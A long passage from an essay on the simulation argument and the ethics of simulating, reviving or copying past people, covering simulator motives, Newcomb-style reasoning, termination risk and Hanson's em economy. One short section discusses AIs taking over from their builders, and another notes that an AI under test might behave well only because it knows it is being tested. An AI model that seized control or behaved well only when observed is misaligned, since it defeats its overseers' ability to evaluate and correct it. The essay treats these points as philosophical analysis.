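Even if most survivors were kind, they might be kind only to one another. Wójtowicz asks whether superhumans would feel compassion for other superhumans, for animals, or for artificial intelligence. He also wonders whether compassion would have any value for beings who no longer suffer. Cannon concedes that "compassion" needs a fuller definition, and says he would base it on observable behaviour because we cannot access the emotions of such beings.

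Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, argues that intelligence tends towards cooperation when its power is close to that of other intelligences, and that at the limit nobody could tell this cooperation from compassion. Simulated people have far less power than their simulators. They can't retaliate, and they have nothing to offer that a simulator couldn't take. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Joshua Fox's point that kindness used as a means to an end depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward. Since simulated people couldn't do this, it would soon become obvious whether a simulator was compassionate or had merely been cooperating.

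Societies can be peaceful among equals and brutal to others. Classical Athens shared political power unusually widely among its male citizens but kept slaves. Peaceful democracies today run factory farms. Peter Turchin (not the Turchin behind *You Only Live Twice*), who studies how human societies evolve, accepts that large cooperating groups have suppressed violence among their own members. But he denies that this makes a peaceful meeting with aliens likely, citing past wars between culturally dissimilar peoples.

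Version 3.0 of Cannon's argument, which was experimental, came closer to dealing with this. In it, Cannon supposed that posthumans would connect experientially with their creations, and concluded that they would be more compassionate towards us than we can imagine. A simulator who felt the pain of simulated people would have a good reason to prevent it, however powerless those people were. But a civilisation could survive dangerous technology without building such a connection, and Cannon based the next version on destructive capacity again.

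In the 2008 talk, the speakers also argued that any civilisation that could have stopped our progress but hasn't must be at least benevolent enough to let it continue. They called this their weakest argument, and compared such a civilisation to someone who finds an anthill in the back yard and could destroy it at any time. But most people who leave an anthill alone do so because they have other things to do, not out of kindness to the ants.

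Decentralisation can make simulated people less safe. If a million individuals can each run a simulation and 99.9% of them are kind, a thousand are not. A moral consensus would not stop those thousand unless the civilisation could enforce it, which requires some central power.

Cannon concludes that superhuman civilisations are probably kinder than we are and that one of them probably created our world. Even if both claims are true, our creator could be unkind, because the civilisations that create the most worlds may not be typical. Suppose 81% of surviving civilisations are kind, as in the first example, but each unkind one runs ten times as many simulations as each kind one. Kind civilisations would then run about 30% of all simulations.

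### If an AI takes over

An AI might eventually replace the civilisation that built it. Its builders would be the ones who had survived the dangerous period, so their kindness would be evidence about the AI only if they had passed it on. If half of the kind survivors in the first example later lost control to AIs that didn't share their values, kind powers would make up about 41% of the total.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour. It might find kindness useful, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, describes the opposing view that because humans can ask whether their goals are morally defensible, a superintelligence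 could too. It probably could, but it might then decide to keep its goals.

Several AIs of similar strength might also face a filter. If each could destroy the others, the survivors would presumably be those that had learned to cooperate, but this would again be peace among equals. Bostrom suggests that superintelligences, simulators and alien civilisations might develop shared norms. He expects an AI to follow these norms if doing so serves its own interests, but to follow them for moral reasons only if it already has moral motives.

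He leaves open how such norms would weigh different parties, but mentions possibilities such as a vote for each person or a vote for each joule of free energy. Simulated people might do well under the first system but would do terribly under the second. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Bostrom's idea needs better grounding for its assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AI. That seems fair, since nobody has observed aliens or AI of that kind.

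### Treating the simulated as you hope to be treated

A civilisation that simulates people has little to fear from them, but it may be simulated itself and have reason to fear its own simulators. In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris places an unsimulated civilisation at level 0, the simulations it runs at level 1, any simulations run inside those at level 2, and so on. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that if nobody could be sure of being at level 0, everybody would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even a civilisation that really was at level 0 would then have this reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's reason to do so. He called this a virtuous circle.

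Bradford, West and Cannon made this one of the arguments in their 2008 talk. A civilisation that creates many worlds like those in its past would realise that somebody had probably created its own world, so it would treat its creations at least as well as it hoped its own creator would treat it. The argument suits Mormon belief, and the speakers quote Joseph Smith's teaching that God was once as we are now.

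They thought the motive might be fear of punishment, but found it more persuasive that creators would love their creations as parents love their children. A simulator who felt such love wouldn't need an argument about its own simulators. Cannon left reciprocity out of the formal argument in 2010, and in 2026 he described it as a weaker special case of the current version. Reciprocity looks more like a separate argument, because it would give simulators a reason to treat simulated people well, whereas cooperation among equals offers nothing to people who are powerless.

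If simulators watch and hand out rewards, good behaviour causes good treatment, and any self-interested civilisation that thinks it might be simulated should take this into account. But it can't easily know what they would reward. Simulators who wanted an accurate history might punish a kind act that made it less accurate.

A simulator can also reason this way when it thinks nobody is watching. It might suppose that others in its position think much as it does, so that if it chooses kindness, its own simulators probably chose kindness too. In that case it should be kind when

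$$q\,\Delta\,B > c$$

Here $q$ is its credence that it lives in a simulation, $B$ is what it would gain from having kind simulators rather than unkind ones, and $c$ is what it would lose by treating its own simulated people well. $\Delta$ measures how strongly its choice is evidence about its simulators, and equals the probability that they are kind given that it is kind, minus the probability that they are kind given that it isn't. With invented values of $q = 0.9$, $\Delta = 0.2$, $B = 1{,}000$ and $c = 50$, the left side is 180, which is greater than $c$, so kindness is worthwhile.

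Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this sort is a reason to act, and they usually debate the question using Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. An evidential decision theorist takes only the second box, because nearly everyone who does so gets $1 million. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000.

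A causal decision theorist running a simulation would reason in the same way. Unless her own simulators are watching and will respond, how she treats the people in her simulation cannot affect how her simulators treat her. Her kindness might be evidence that they are kind, but she would not sacrifice anything just to obtain that evidence. In the inequality, she would replace $\Delta$ with the amount by which her choice changes her simulators' behaviour, which is zero.

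A simulator who is certain that nobody is simulating them has $q = 0$ and no reason to be kind under either theory. Such certainty might be common among the most powerful simulators. Bostrom noted in 2003 that simulating a posthuman civilisation might take so much computing power that simulators would end the simulation just before their subjects became posthuman. If they always did, anyone able to run simulations could infer that they were not in one. In a 2024 paper he added that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have.

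The size of $\Delta$ is also hard to judge. Simulators who rerun their own history might produce successors who think much as they do, which would make $\Delta$ large. But if simulators run histories for many different reasons, one civilisation's kindness is weak evidence about another's. A superintelligence might also mainly hope that its simulators will give it more computing power and leave it alone. If it treated simulated humans as it hoped to be treated, it would leave them alone even during famines.

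### Building heavens as evidence of heaven

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015), a LessWrong post, uses this reasoning to propose that future people run simulations of worlds like ours and move anyone who dies in one to a very long and pleasant afterlife with their friends and family. The more likely we are to build such simulations, the more confident we should be that we already live in one. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem would then have a personal reason to help build them, because doing so would be evidence that an afterlife awaits them and those they have lost. The "Calvin" in the title refers to Calvinists, who believe that God's grace can't be resisted but may still act in line with an outcome that seems already settled.

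The author uses made-up figures to show how a reader's credence might rise. It is 1% after she learns of the simulation argument, 4% once many people are raising money for the project, 20% when the simulations have been built but not switched on, and 50% when they are running. It rises to 95% if 99% of them go on to produce simulations of their own.

The author thinks that causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, should also become more confident, because a world in which some people badly want to build heavens is evidence that people one level down wanted the same. This reasoning is sound, since our own motives are among the few clues we have about simulators who resemble us, but it gives causal decision theorists no selfish reason to join in. They can raise their credence a little because other people want to build heavens, and still keep their money. The author hopes that some of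 them would help anyway out of altruism.

One commenter extended the argument to someone who expects to lose his job tomorrow unless a one-in-a-thousand quantum event happens. The commenter said he could make millions of simulations of himself in which the event happens, and then expect to keep the job. The author replied that this might raise his confidence, but that it was an open question whether it would make the outcome more likely.

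Another commenter objected that if heavenly simulations were common, we should expect to find ourselves already in heaven. For someone who lives 80 years on Earth and 8,000 in the afterlife, only about 1% of experience comes before death. Being on Earth is therefore evidence against such simulations if we count moments of experience, but not if we count people, because everyone in them has to live through the earthly part first.

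The proposal also limits how kind its simulators can be. Their simulated people must be unable to tell their lives from ours, or the simulations would not be evidence about our situation. So the simulators have to reproduce wars, cancer and bereavement, and can be generous to people only after they die. The simulators also don't need to recreate any particular person from the past. The author says the people in these simulations would be new and unique, so a widow who supported the project would provide an afterlife for strangers in the hope that someone had done the same for her husband.

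### Cooperation between universes

Turchin applies a similar idea to resurrecting people from incomplete records of their lives. In his example, Bob wants to revive his friend John Smith but remembers only that the surname was either Smith or Simpson. The surname represents everything about John that the records leave out. Bob uses a quantum coin to choose between the two names.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results occur, in separate branches. John Smith comes back in only half of them, so Turchin says Smith's measure, or share of existence, has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Turchin then imagines a second universe, identical to the first except that the dead friend was John Simpson. The Bob there has the same vague memory and tosses the same kind of coin.

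| Universe | Friend who died | John Smith's measure after the toss | John Simpson's measure after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | John Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | John Simpson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | | 1 | 1 |

Across the two universes, neither man has lost anything. But half of the revived copies of John Smith live in a universe where no John Smith had died, and where Bob may have been hoping for somebody else. Real cases would involve far more missing information. If gigabytes were missing, Turchin estimates that something like $10^{10^9}$ random generators would have to run, which is possible only across a vast number of universes.

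Bob can't influence the other universe, so he has to reason that his counterpart is in the same position and will make the same choice. If he tosses the coin and cares for whoever results, he can expect the other Bob to do the same. His choice is much stronger evidence of his counterpart's choice than a choice at one level of simulation is of a choice at another, because the two Bobs are identical apart from facts that neither remembers. A causal decision theorist would still see no reason to let the other universe affect his choice. Turchin recognises that some Bobs would defect by creating nobody and leaving others to revive their friend. He suggests that if the rate of defection were known, Bobs with more resources could make up the shortfall by creating extra minds.

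The totals in the table also depend on the coin's odds matching how often each possible past occurred. Suppose ten universes fit Bob's memories, and the friend was John Smith in nine of them and Simpson in the other. If revivers in each universe tossed a fair coin, they would on average revive five Smiths and five Simpsons, leaving four of the nine Smiths without a revival and creating four Simpsons too many. To set the odds correctly, revivers would need to know these frequencies, which are hard to learn from inside one universe.

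Every Bob in the example misses his friend before the cooperation begins, so Turchin's scheme might help grieving people make up for lost records, but it gives an indifferent civilisation no reason to start. Such a civilisation would need something in return, and Bostrom's 2024 paper allows that powerful actors with different values might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. For example, a kind civilisation could build something that an indifferent AI in another universe wants to exist, expecting the AI to revive some of its own dead in exchange. Each would have to predict the other accurately without any contact. An AI following causal decision theory would revive nobody, because nothing it did could affect what the other side built.

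## Research, testing and entertainment

Future actors may simulate past people out of curiosity or for entertainment, even if they feel nothing for them. Peter Jenkins, of Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, predicted in *Historical Simulations* (2006) that a future society would very likely want large numbers of completely realistic simulations of the past, and would overcome any ethical and legal obstacles to making them. He concluded that we are probably AIs living in one. In a message to a humanities mailing list, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), he named four uses for such simulations: "reflective nostalgia", historical research, testing new forms of AI, and backing up civilisation in dangerous times.

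Only the backup gives anyone a reason to keep these minds after the work is finished, and a stored file would be enough for that. Nobody would have to run it unless disaster struck.

### Rerunning history

The philosopher Preston Greene describes the research use most fully in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, where he imagines historians who want to know what caused the First World War. They would change something in the years before it, run history forward, and repeat this many times with different changes, because a single run can't separate a cause from a coincidence. If war still broke out by 1916 in 900 of 1,000 runs where the archduke survived his visit to Sarajevo, the assassination would look like little more than a trigger. The world had about 1.8 billion people in 1914, so if the historians simulated everybody, those 1,000 runs would contain about 1.8 trillion people.

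Greene thinks these people would be conscious, if digital minds can be conscious at all, because the computer would have to do nearly what a human mind does to make them behave like real people. This seems right for a study of what the Kaiser would have decided, but many questions need much less detail. In an example from the Prindle Institute, a scientist who simulates two colliding galaxies need only model the large objects inside them. Similarly, a historian of wheat prices could represent each farmer with an equation.

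Researchers already use language models as substitutes for people. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025), which examines whether these models can simulate human behaviour, recommends them for studying social conflict and psychological stress because no real participant suffers. It gives the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners, as an example of a study that causes distress. The ethical advantage lasts only as long as the substitutes feel nothing. A model that has learned from records of what people did may also be a poor guide to what they would have done in unrecorded circumstances, which are the ones that interest historians running simulations. Those historians would therefore have a reason to make the substitutes more detailed, even to the point where mistreating them might cause suffering.

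A preserved brain from the right period would be useful evidence for such a project. But the historians would want it to make their simulation accurate, and might simulate its owner thousands of times without ever reviving him.

### Simulating dangerous centuries

An advanced AI might want to know how it came to exist and what could have existed instead. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "singularity simulation" for a rerun of the years leading up to the first self-improving AI. By varying the starting conditions, the AI could estimate what sorts of AI have arisen on other planets and what share of them are malevolent. It could also test new versions of itself for safety.

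The same paper proposes "Fermi simulations", named after the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there are so many stars. A civilisation could simulate many possible civilisations and count how many survive, to estimate how many neighbours it has and what kind it might meet. Aliens would face this puzzle too, so they might simulate people like us without being our descendants. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* also lists the Fermi paradox among the questions simulations could help answer. The report warns that we can't safely assume that superintelligences, which might work out the answers by reasoning alone, will make large research simulations obsolete before anyone can run them.

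Turchin and colleagues suggest that a Fermi simulation could cover only about 150 years, from the start of the 20th century to the arrival of self-improving AI, because most of the critical choices fall in that period. They also suggest that simulators need to model in detail only the people who could affect the outcome. They estimate that roughly 1,000 people work to prevent global catastrophes. Everyone else could be a background character, whose details the computer fills in only when a fully modeled person meets them.

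This saving is probably overestimated. In 1962 a Soviet submarine officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Nobody listing important people in 1961 would have included him. Simulators who already had the history could include him in a rerun, but if history went differently, the crucial person might be anybody, and the simulators would have to simulate a lot of people properly to find out who.

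For the people inside, the results could be terrible even if the simulators wished them no harm. One of the paper's examples is a nuclear arms race between two powers, which simulators would run repeatedly to see how often it ends in a war that kills nearly everyone and from which civilisation can't recover. Runs that avoid disaster also tend to end, because Turchin and colleagues expect simulators to stop them soon after the new AI appears. Otherwise the AI would start running simulations of its own, and computing costs would rise sharply. They allow that a benevolent AI produced in a run might merge with its creator.

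A Fermi simulation doesn't need anyone who really lived, since an invented civilisation is as good a sample as ours. An AI studying its own origins has more use for particular people, and would want to simulate its developers as accurately as possible. Testing a new AI among simulated humans might require more realistic humans than a historian needs, because a clever AI could notice that its neighbours were crude programs and behave well only because it knew it was in a test.

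### Would research ethics protect them?

According to Greene, Jenkins studied trends in the ethics of clinical research for clues to what future people would think about ending simulations. Greene doubts that this method can reliably predict posthuman morals.

The trend in research ethics since the Second World War doesn't obviously favour the simulators. According to Yanow and Schwartz-Shea, in *Framing "Deception" and "Covertness" in Research*, the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice recur in research policies in the United States and several other English-speaking countries. These principles come from the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the later declarations of Geneva and Helsinki. Reviewers who applied these principles would find it hard to approve a simulated world war.

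Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, which the people running Jenkins's simulations couldn't obtain. Jenkins says the inhabitants must be unaware of their situation, or their behaviour "would not be genuine" (from the paper's conclusion, quoted in lachance's 2006 *Are we really simulating AI?*). lachance replies that history is full of irony and of people discussing what is real, so a good simulation should have room for such talk. That is a fair point about letting inhabitants suspect they are simulated, and a simulated 21st century without any simulation theorists would be less accurate. But asking inhabitants for consent would go beyond allowing suspicion, because it would give them proof that they are simulated.

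Ethics committees sometimes approve studies that deceive people. They usually want the risk to be small, the question to be unanswerable by honest means, and the researchers to tell the subjects the truth afterwards. Historians simulating a world war could perhaps show that they had no honest alternative, but the risk to the subjects would be large. Many subjects would also die during the study, so the researchers would have to restore them to tell them the truth. Restoring a soldier killed at Verdun for this purpose would be close to the afterlife that Turchin proposed for other reasons.

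Such simulations would also be hard to reconcile with the principles of beneficence and justice, because the simulators would get the knowledge while the simulated people would bear all the harm. The Declaration of Helsinki addresses a similar problem for patients who can't consent by limiting research that won't benefit them to minimal risk.

The Sentience Institute is more hopeful, suggesting that simulated tests could reduce participants' suffering or make consent possible where it otherwise isn't. For instance, a future volunteer might agree to live through a simulation of the London Blitz with her memory of agreeing blocked. She would have consented in advance, but she couldn't use the usual right to withdraw because she wouldn't know she was in a study. If the researchers ran a thousand copies of her, each copy would be bound by a decision it couldn't remember. It's also hard to imagine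 enough people volunteering to populate a simulated London.

Existing research ethics standards would rule out most detailed simulations of bad periods, but it is uncertain whether anyone would apply them. United States federal regulations define a human subject as a living individual, and officials could easily decide that a reconstructed Londoner was a dead person's data or a piece of software. Jenkins may be right that simulators would get past the obstacles, because the simulated people, who have the most to lose, would have no say in how the rules classify them. Someone running a simulation at home for fun might never go before a review board.

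### Stories and parties

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) thinks that perhaps the vast majority of our descendants' historical simulations will be for stories and play. He bases this guess on the simulations people make now and why they make them. Some are for study, but people put far more effort into plays, films and games. He accepts that future tastes will differ from ours in ways we can't foresee, and offers the method only as a rough guide.

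In his main example, somebody in the future asks to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and include only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the player gets tired of the party and goes for a walk, the computer might erase the partygoers and use the freed capacity to simulate people in the street.

The simulators don't revive the film actor, the only person in this story who is still remembered, because the guest takes his place. The others could be anyone who looks right in evening dress. If they are conscious, each remembers a whole life and expects to go to work on Monday, but exists for only a few hours.

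Hanson concludes that a partygoer who wants to live longer should stop the guest from leaving and make sure he has a good time, and needn't save for retirement. More generally, he thinks people who might be living in an entertainment should be dramatic, which for him includes being funny, violent or pathetic. These people could fare badly, because even an audience that isn't cruel may prefer a doomed love affair to forty years of contented marriage. Turchin and colleagues think most real lives are too boring for a player to want, which suggests that an entertainer would leave the contented couple out or use them as background.

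Background characters may not need minds. Hanson imagines crowds run by very simple programs that wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did, or by recordings of people from earlier simulations. This would work for a crowd across the street, but it's harder to see how it would work for a wife. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers a lone emulated human in an isolated computer and asks whether anyone could simulate the experience of human company without simulating the other humans. A program without a mind could surely chat about the weather, but to go undetected through decades of marriage, it might have to do most of what a mind does.

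Some designs would fall between these cases. The computer might run a woman at the bar as a crude program until the guest walks up to her, then replace the program with a complete mind for the five minutes they talk. That would reduce the number of conscious people at any moment, but each would live for only minutes.

Hanson's analogy gives much less support to conscious characters than to simulations in general. As far as anyone knows, no character in a film or game has ever felt anything, and audiences don't mind. If people keep wanting what they want now, convincing behaviour will be enough. But characters might become conscious by accident. Ted Snyder, in an essay on simulations in science fiction, retells a *Star Trek* story in which a crew member changes a Sherlock Holmes game because his friend solved the mystery at once. The change unintentionally makes the villain, Professor Moriarty,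 conscious. The story is fiction, but real players also ask for better opponents, and a designer who kept improving these opponents might not notice when they began to have experiences.

Simulations made for nostalgia could be gentler. Snyder also describes the television episode "San Junipero", in which elderly and dying people visit a simulated seaside town in the 1980s and can move there permanently when they die. They know where they are and chose to come. A simulation like this doesn't need to deceive anyone, since its purpose is to please the people inside it, and programs can fill supporting roles such as bartenders.

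### A preserved brain as a plaything

In *Recreational Cryonics*, a LessWrong post, topynate (2014) worries that people with preserved brains could lose control of their scans. A future society might make your brain data available to everybody, so that anyone could run you on a whim. Because you can't know that society's ethics in advance, topynate suggests, the result might be worse than not existing. One commenter replied that the idea was at least ten years old and was his own main reason for not signing up for cryonics.

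topynate then tries to refute the worry. If enough people had the computing power to do this, one of them would use it to build an AI that took over, so the open society wouldn't last unless a ruling AI allowed it to. And an AI that didn't care about humans would have better uses for its computers than tormenting them. This is less comforting than it sounds. A ruling AI might protect its citizens' freedom to do as they like with their property, and count old brain scans as property.

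topynate isn't fully reassured either, and suggests that even a very rational AI would spend a little of its time on play, since it couldn't know beforehand which ideas would turn out to be useful. It might try out every thought experiment humans ever recorded. With ten billion people, a thousand ideas each and $10^{30}$ operations per idea, that would take

$$10^{10} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{30} = 10^{43} \text{ operations},$$

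which by topynate's estimate a 10,000-tonne computer could do in one second while working far below the physical limits. Quite a few famous thought experiments involve people suffering horribly.

Another commenter asked, "Why play with humans?" and argued that an AI would find copies of itself more interesting, and that if it did want lesser minds, it could invent them more easily than it could repair a frozen brain. That seems a good answer for someone who is still frozen, because a thought experiment about a man tied to a railway track will work with any man. It is a weaker answer for someone whose scan is already in circulation, because running a finished file might be the easiest way to get a human mind, and a bored person could do it just because it was easy.

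### Why simulations end

Simulators might shut down a simulation once it has answered a historian's question or entertained a player, because someone else may want the computer. Bostrom suggested they might also stop one when the people in it can run simulations themselves, to avoid using the extra computing power. Greene calls this the hanging problem, since the program might never finish, and programmers today usually kill such programs. Jenkins also thought simulations would stop at the date when the technology first became widely available, which he estimated as 2050, and that planning beyond then was futile. That date now looks early compared with neuroscientists' forecasts for human emulation, but a later date would only postpone the problem.

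Simulators could instead try to edit the program, for example by making the inhabitants lose interest in building simulations. Greene replies that this would spoil the research, because people with altered desires would no longer show how real people would have behaved. This objection hardly applies to entertainment, which doesn't have to be accurate, so a player could keep a world running for as long as he liked it.

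Greene mainly argues that a policy of ending such simulations is dangerous for whoever adopts it. If we programmed our simulations to stop just before their inhabitants started their own, we would have evidence that our simulators had programmed our world to stop just before we started ours. Allowing a few levels of nested simulations wouldn't remove the danger, since we might be on the last one.

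He works through a small case. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will simulate her past life millions of times, with variations that she can't tell from reality when she is inside. If a simulated Margaret decides to run the program, her simulation stops. Otherwise she lives out her life. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and gives not running it a value of 0 in both cases. If $p$ is the probability that she is the original given that she runs it, the expected value of running it is

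$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if she runs the program, they probably do too. With a million of them, $p$ is about one in a million and the expected value is almost −1. An evidential decision theorist would therefore not run the program.

A causal decision theorist should run the simulation if she thinks the chance that doing so would end her is below 50%, but her estimate changes as she deliberates. The more she leans towards running it, the more likely it seems that she is simulated, which makes running it look fatal. When she leans against it, she becomes more confident that she is the original, and running it looks safe again. Some causal theorists would say she has no stable answer. Greene thinks running it is intuitively irrational.

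Greene thinks real civilisations would have reason not to run simulations even though they wouldn't be sure that doing so would get them killed. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed extreme rewards to justify switching it on. He applies the same reasoning to experiments that look for signs that we are simulated. A positive result might change history enough to ruin the simulators' data, unless they were studying what people do when they find out.

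Turchin and colleagues object that in a large enough universe somebody will take the risk. They also note that if our simulators are aliens, we can infer less about what they have done from what we would do. Cautious civilisations may well follow Greene's reasoning and run no simulations, but then the only civilisations running them would be reckless ones.

Turchin and colleagues propose a kinder way to stop simulations of past minds. Humanity would allow these simulations only if the minds moved to a paradise when the simulation ended. The simulators could run the paradise slowly to save computing power. Like the proposal to build heavens, this policy would also benefit whoever adopted it. Greene considers the idea that we might be "uploaded to paradise" and, for now, compares it to speculative theology. The policy also doesn't address how people live before the simulation ends.

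### Does switching people off harm them?

If a simulation stops between one moment and the next, nobody inside feels it happen, though Turchin and colleagues also imagine slower endings in which servers fail at different times and perhaps the stars go out first. Even a painless death can be bad for someone because of the life she loses. The woman at Hanson's party loses the decades she was expecting. The simulators never meant to give her those decades, but they could have, and they chose to create someone who had plans. If she were instead in a plague simulation with a week of agony ahead of her, stopping it might be the best thing they could do for her.

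Some people think the loss is smaller when copies survive. Turchin and colleagues give the example of ten exact copies of a person in different simulations, nine of which stop. Whether the person survives in the tenth depends on one's view of personal identity. This offers little comfort in historical research, where the runs differ on purpose. After a few years, a woman in one run may have a different husband and children from her counterpart in another. If her run stops, her counterpart's survival does nothing for her children.

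Greene discusses a similar suggestion, that ending our simulation would be less bad than destroying an unsimulated world because conscious life would continue elsewhere. He answers that many cosmologists think the universe is infinite and contains people just like us anyway, yet we don't usually conclude that our own destruction would be a minor matter.

*Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the experiences of observers, takes a more radical view. It holds that running a closed simulation "merely displays" a world rather than creating it. If so, stopping the computer would presumably end the display without affecting the inhabitants' lives. However, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses a related theory, cautions that stopping a simulation isn't automatically harmless just because some continuation of first-person experience may still be possible, and that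 ethical conclusions need further premises about consciousness, welfare and identity.

Much also depends on what the simulators save. In the *Star Trek* story, the captain offers to store Moriarty in the ship's memory until someone finds a way to let him out. A person whose final state is saved is much like someone in cryonic storage, and the real loss comes if somebody deletes the file. But researchers might keep only the starting conditions, which take up less space and are enough to repeat the experiment. They would then have to run the whole war again to get anyone back.

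## Labour and profit

A historian has no further use for a simulated soldier once the experiment is over, but an employer would keep him running for as long as he earned more than he cost, even if no one loved him or found him interesting. Employers might therefore bring back people whom no one would bring back for other reasons. But they would also compare these people with every other available worker, and most of the dead would be less profitable than the alternatives.

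### When a revived worker would pay

Suppose a company wants to rent out copies of a preserved person's mind. It first pays a fixed cost $F$ to obtain the brain, repair and scan it, and train one copy for a modern job. Each copy then costs $r$ a year to run and does work worth $v$ a year to a customer. The customer could instead hire the best alternative worker for $w$ a year, and won't pay more than that for work of the same quality. If $N$ copies work for $T$ years, the company makes money when

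$$N\,T\,\bigl(\min(v, w) - r\bigr) > F$$

In an invented example, $F$ is $11 million, $r$ is $20,000 and $v$ is $100,000. The table shows how many copy-years (one copy working for one year) the company needs to get its money back.

| Yearly price of the best alternative worker | Yearly profit per copy | Copy-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | $80,000 | about 138 |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | 2,200 |
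| $20,100 | $100 | 110,000 |
| $15,000 | −$5,000 | never |

In the top row, a single copy would take about 138 years to repay the company, and a thousand copies would take about 50 days. Making more copies can therefore recover almost any initial cost, unless a rival charges less than a copy costs to run, in which case every extra copy adds to the loss.

Copying also concentrates demand on very few people. *Replication Ethics* argues that scanning one brain and making many copies would probably take fewer resources than scanning many different brains. A company with a scan of one excellent tax lawyer would rather run 10,000 copies of her than scan 10,000 lawyers, and a slightly worse lawyer might not be worth scanning.

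### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to work out what such an economy would be like. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are the first cheap form of human-level AI. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he also assumes strong competition, little regulation, and ems that their owners can copy, erase, speed up or slow down but not edit. He presents this as a forecast of what would happen if people did little to prevent it, and doesn't recommend it.

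Employers in this economy choose from everyone alive and copy the most productive. Hanson guesses that most ems would be copies of a few hundred people, each with millions or billions of copies. If employers picked 300 people out of eight billion, they would pick about one in 27 million. If they picked at the same rate from a million people in storage, the chance that they would choose even one is about 4%.

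A preserved person's chances would usually be worse than that. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told Fitch that the first ems would come from occupations with many potential customers, such as software engineering and law. Employers would soon switch to younger and more flexible people, because the work would increasingly be in the ems' own world. He expects even an em to become too inflexible after perhaps a century of experience. An accountant who died at 84 and spent 150 years in liquid nitrogen would have outdated skills and little flexibility.

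However, an employer might find preserved people easier to recruit than living ones. The early scans would probably destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would have to give up their biological life, and perhaps few of the most productive people would agree. Someone in storage has already died and can't bargain. Hanson thinks the need for volunteers makes mass slavery less likely, since people would agree to a scan only if they expected not to be slaves. This protects a preserved person much less, because she agreed to storage decades earlier and can't withdraw if the first ems are treated badly. She would depend on whatever legal protection still existed.

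Wages would fall because anyone could make more workers. Copying an em would be profitable as long as the copy earned more than it cost to run, so people would keep making copies until pay barely covered hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson says only a strong and intrusive worldwide limit on the number of ems could prevent this.

Most copies would also have short lives. Hanson describes an em plumber who gets ready for work each day and is then copied a thousand times. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After 20 years, the surviving plumber remembers a life of leisure with two hours of work a day, but about 7.3 million copies have ended after a single job, and more than 99% of the copies' total waking time was spent working.

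### Would these lives be worth living?

Hanson expects ems to live and work mostly in virtual reality, with beautiful bodies and no pain, hunger or disease. He thinks a vast number of them would find their lives worth living. But ems would also work for half or more of their waking hours, have less democracy, and live under a class system based on how fast each mind runs.

The copies that end after two hours are harder to assess. Hanson compares them to someone who takes a drug at a party, knowing that he won't remember the evening. Towards the end, he could believe that he is about to die, or that he will be the same person tomorrow with a gap in his memory. Hanson predicts that ems would take the second view, because a competitive economy would select people who could live with it. He doesn't claim that the view is philosophically correct. A preserved person whom a company pulled out of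 storage for a rare skill might not be one of those people, and if a copy of her ended every afternoon, each copy could be terrified.

A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so its human relatives would struggle to look after it. A son who went away for a weekend would miss more than five years of his emulated mother's life. Retirement would be affordable for ems who reached it, because running a mind at 1% of its working speed costs about 1% as much. But Hanson concedes that retirement homes might not keep their promises, and a retiree running at that speed would take longer to notice.

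The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks the book gets the workers' characters wrong. In an Econlib post (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. In another post (2016), he concludes that such ems would differ only modestly from other AI, and that it is silly to discuss their love lives and religion. Hanson also predicts workaholics, but he expects them to be married and religious because those traits correlate with productivity today.

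If Caplan is right, the typical em might suffer less than readers fear, because employers would have chosen it for contentment. This is little comfort to an ordinary person in storage, because employers would either pass her over or use her even though she is not the sort of person who enjoys this life.

Caplan also thinks Hanson's attempts to reassure readers backfire. Hanson reminds them that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. That shows people can endure such an economy and often value their lives in it, but someone who paid for preservation presumably hoped for more than a subsistence income.

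When an audience member asked about ems that are legally property, Hanson answered that slavery would change less than one might think. Slaves are most valuable when wages are high. If free workers earn only enough to exist, owning a slave costs about as much as hiring a free worker, who is less likely to revolt. Hanson seems right about the money, but a free worker can still refuse a task or leave, and those rights matter a great deal to someone whose employer can copy or erase her. His argument is also weakest for a mind with a rare skill, before competitors have driven its price down. In the top row of the table, a thousand copies would earn $80 million a year more than they cost to run, and an owner who didn't have to pay them could keep all of it.

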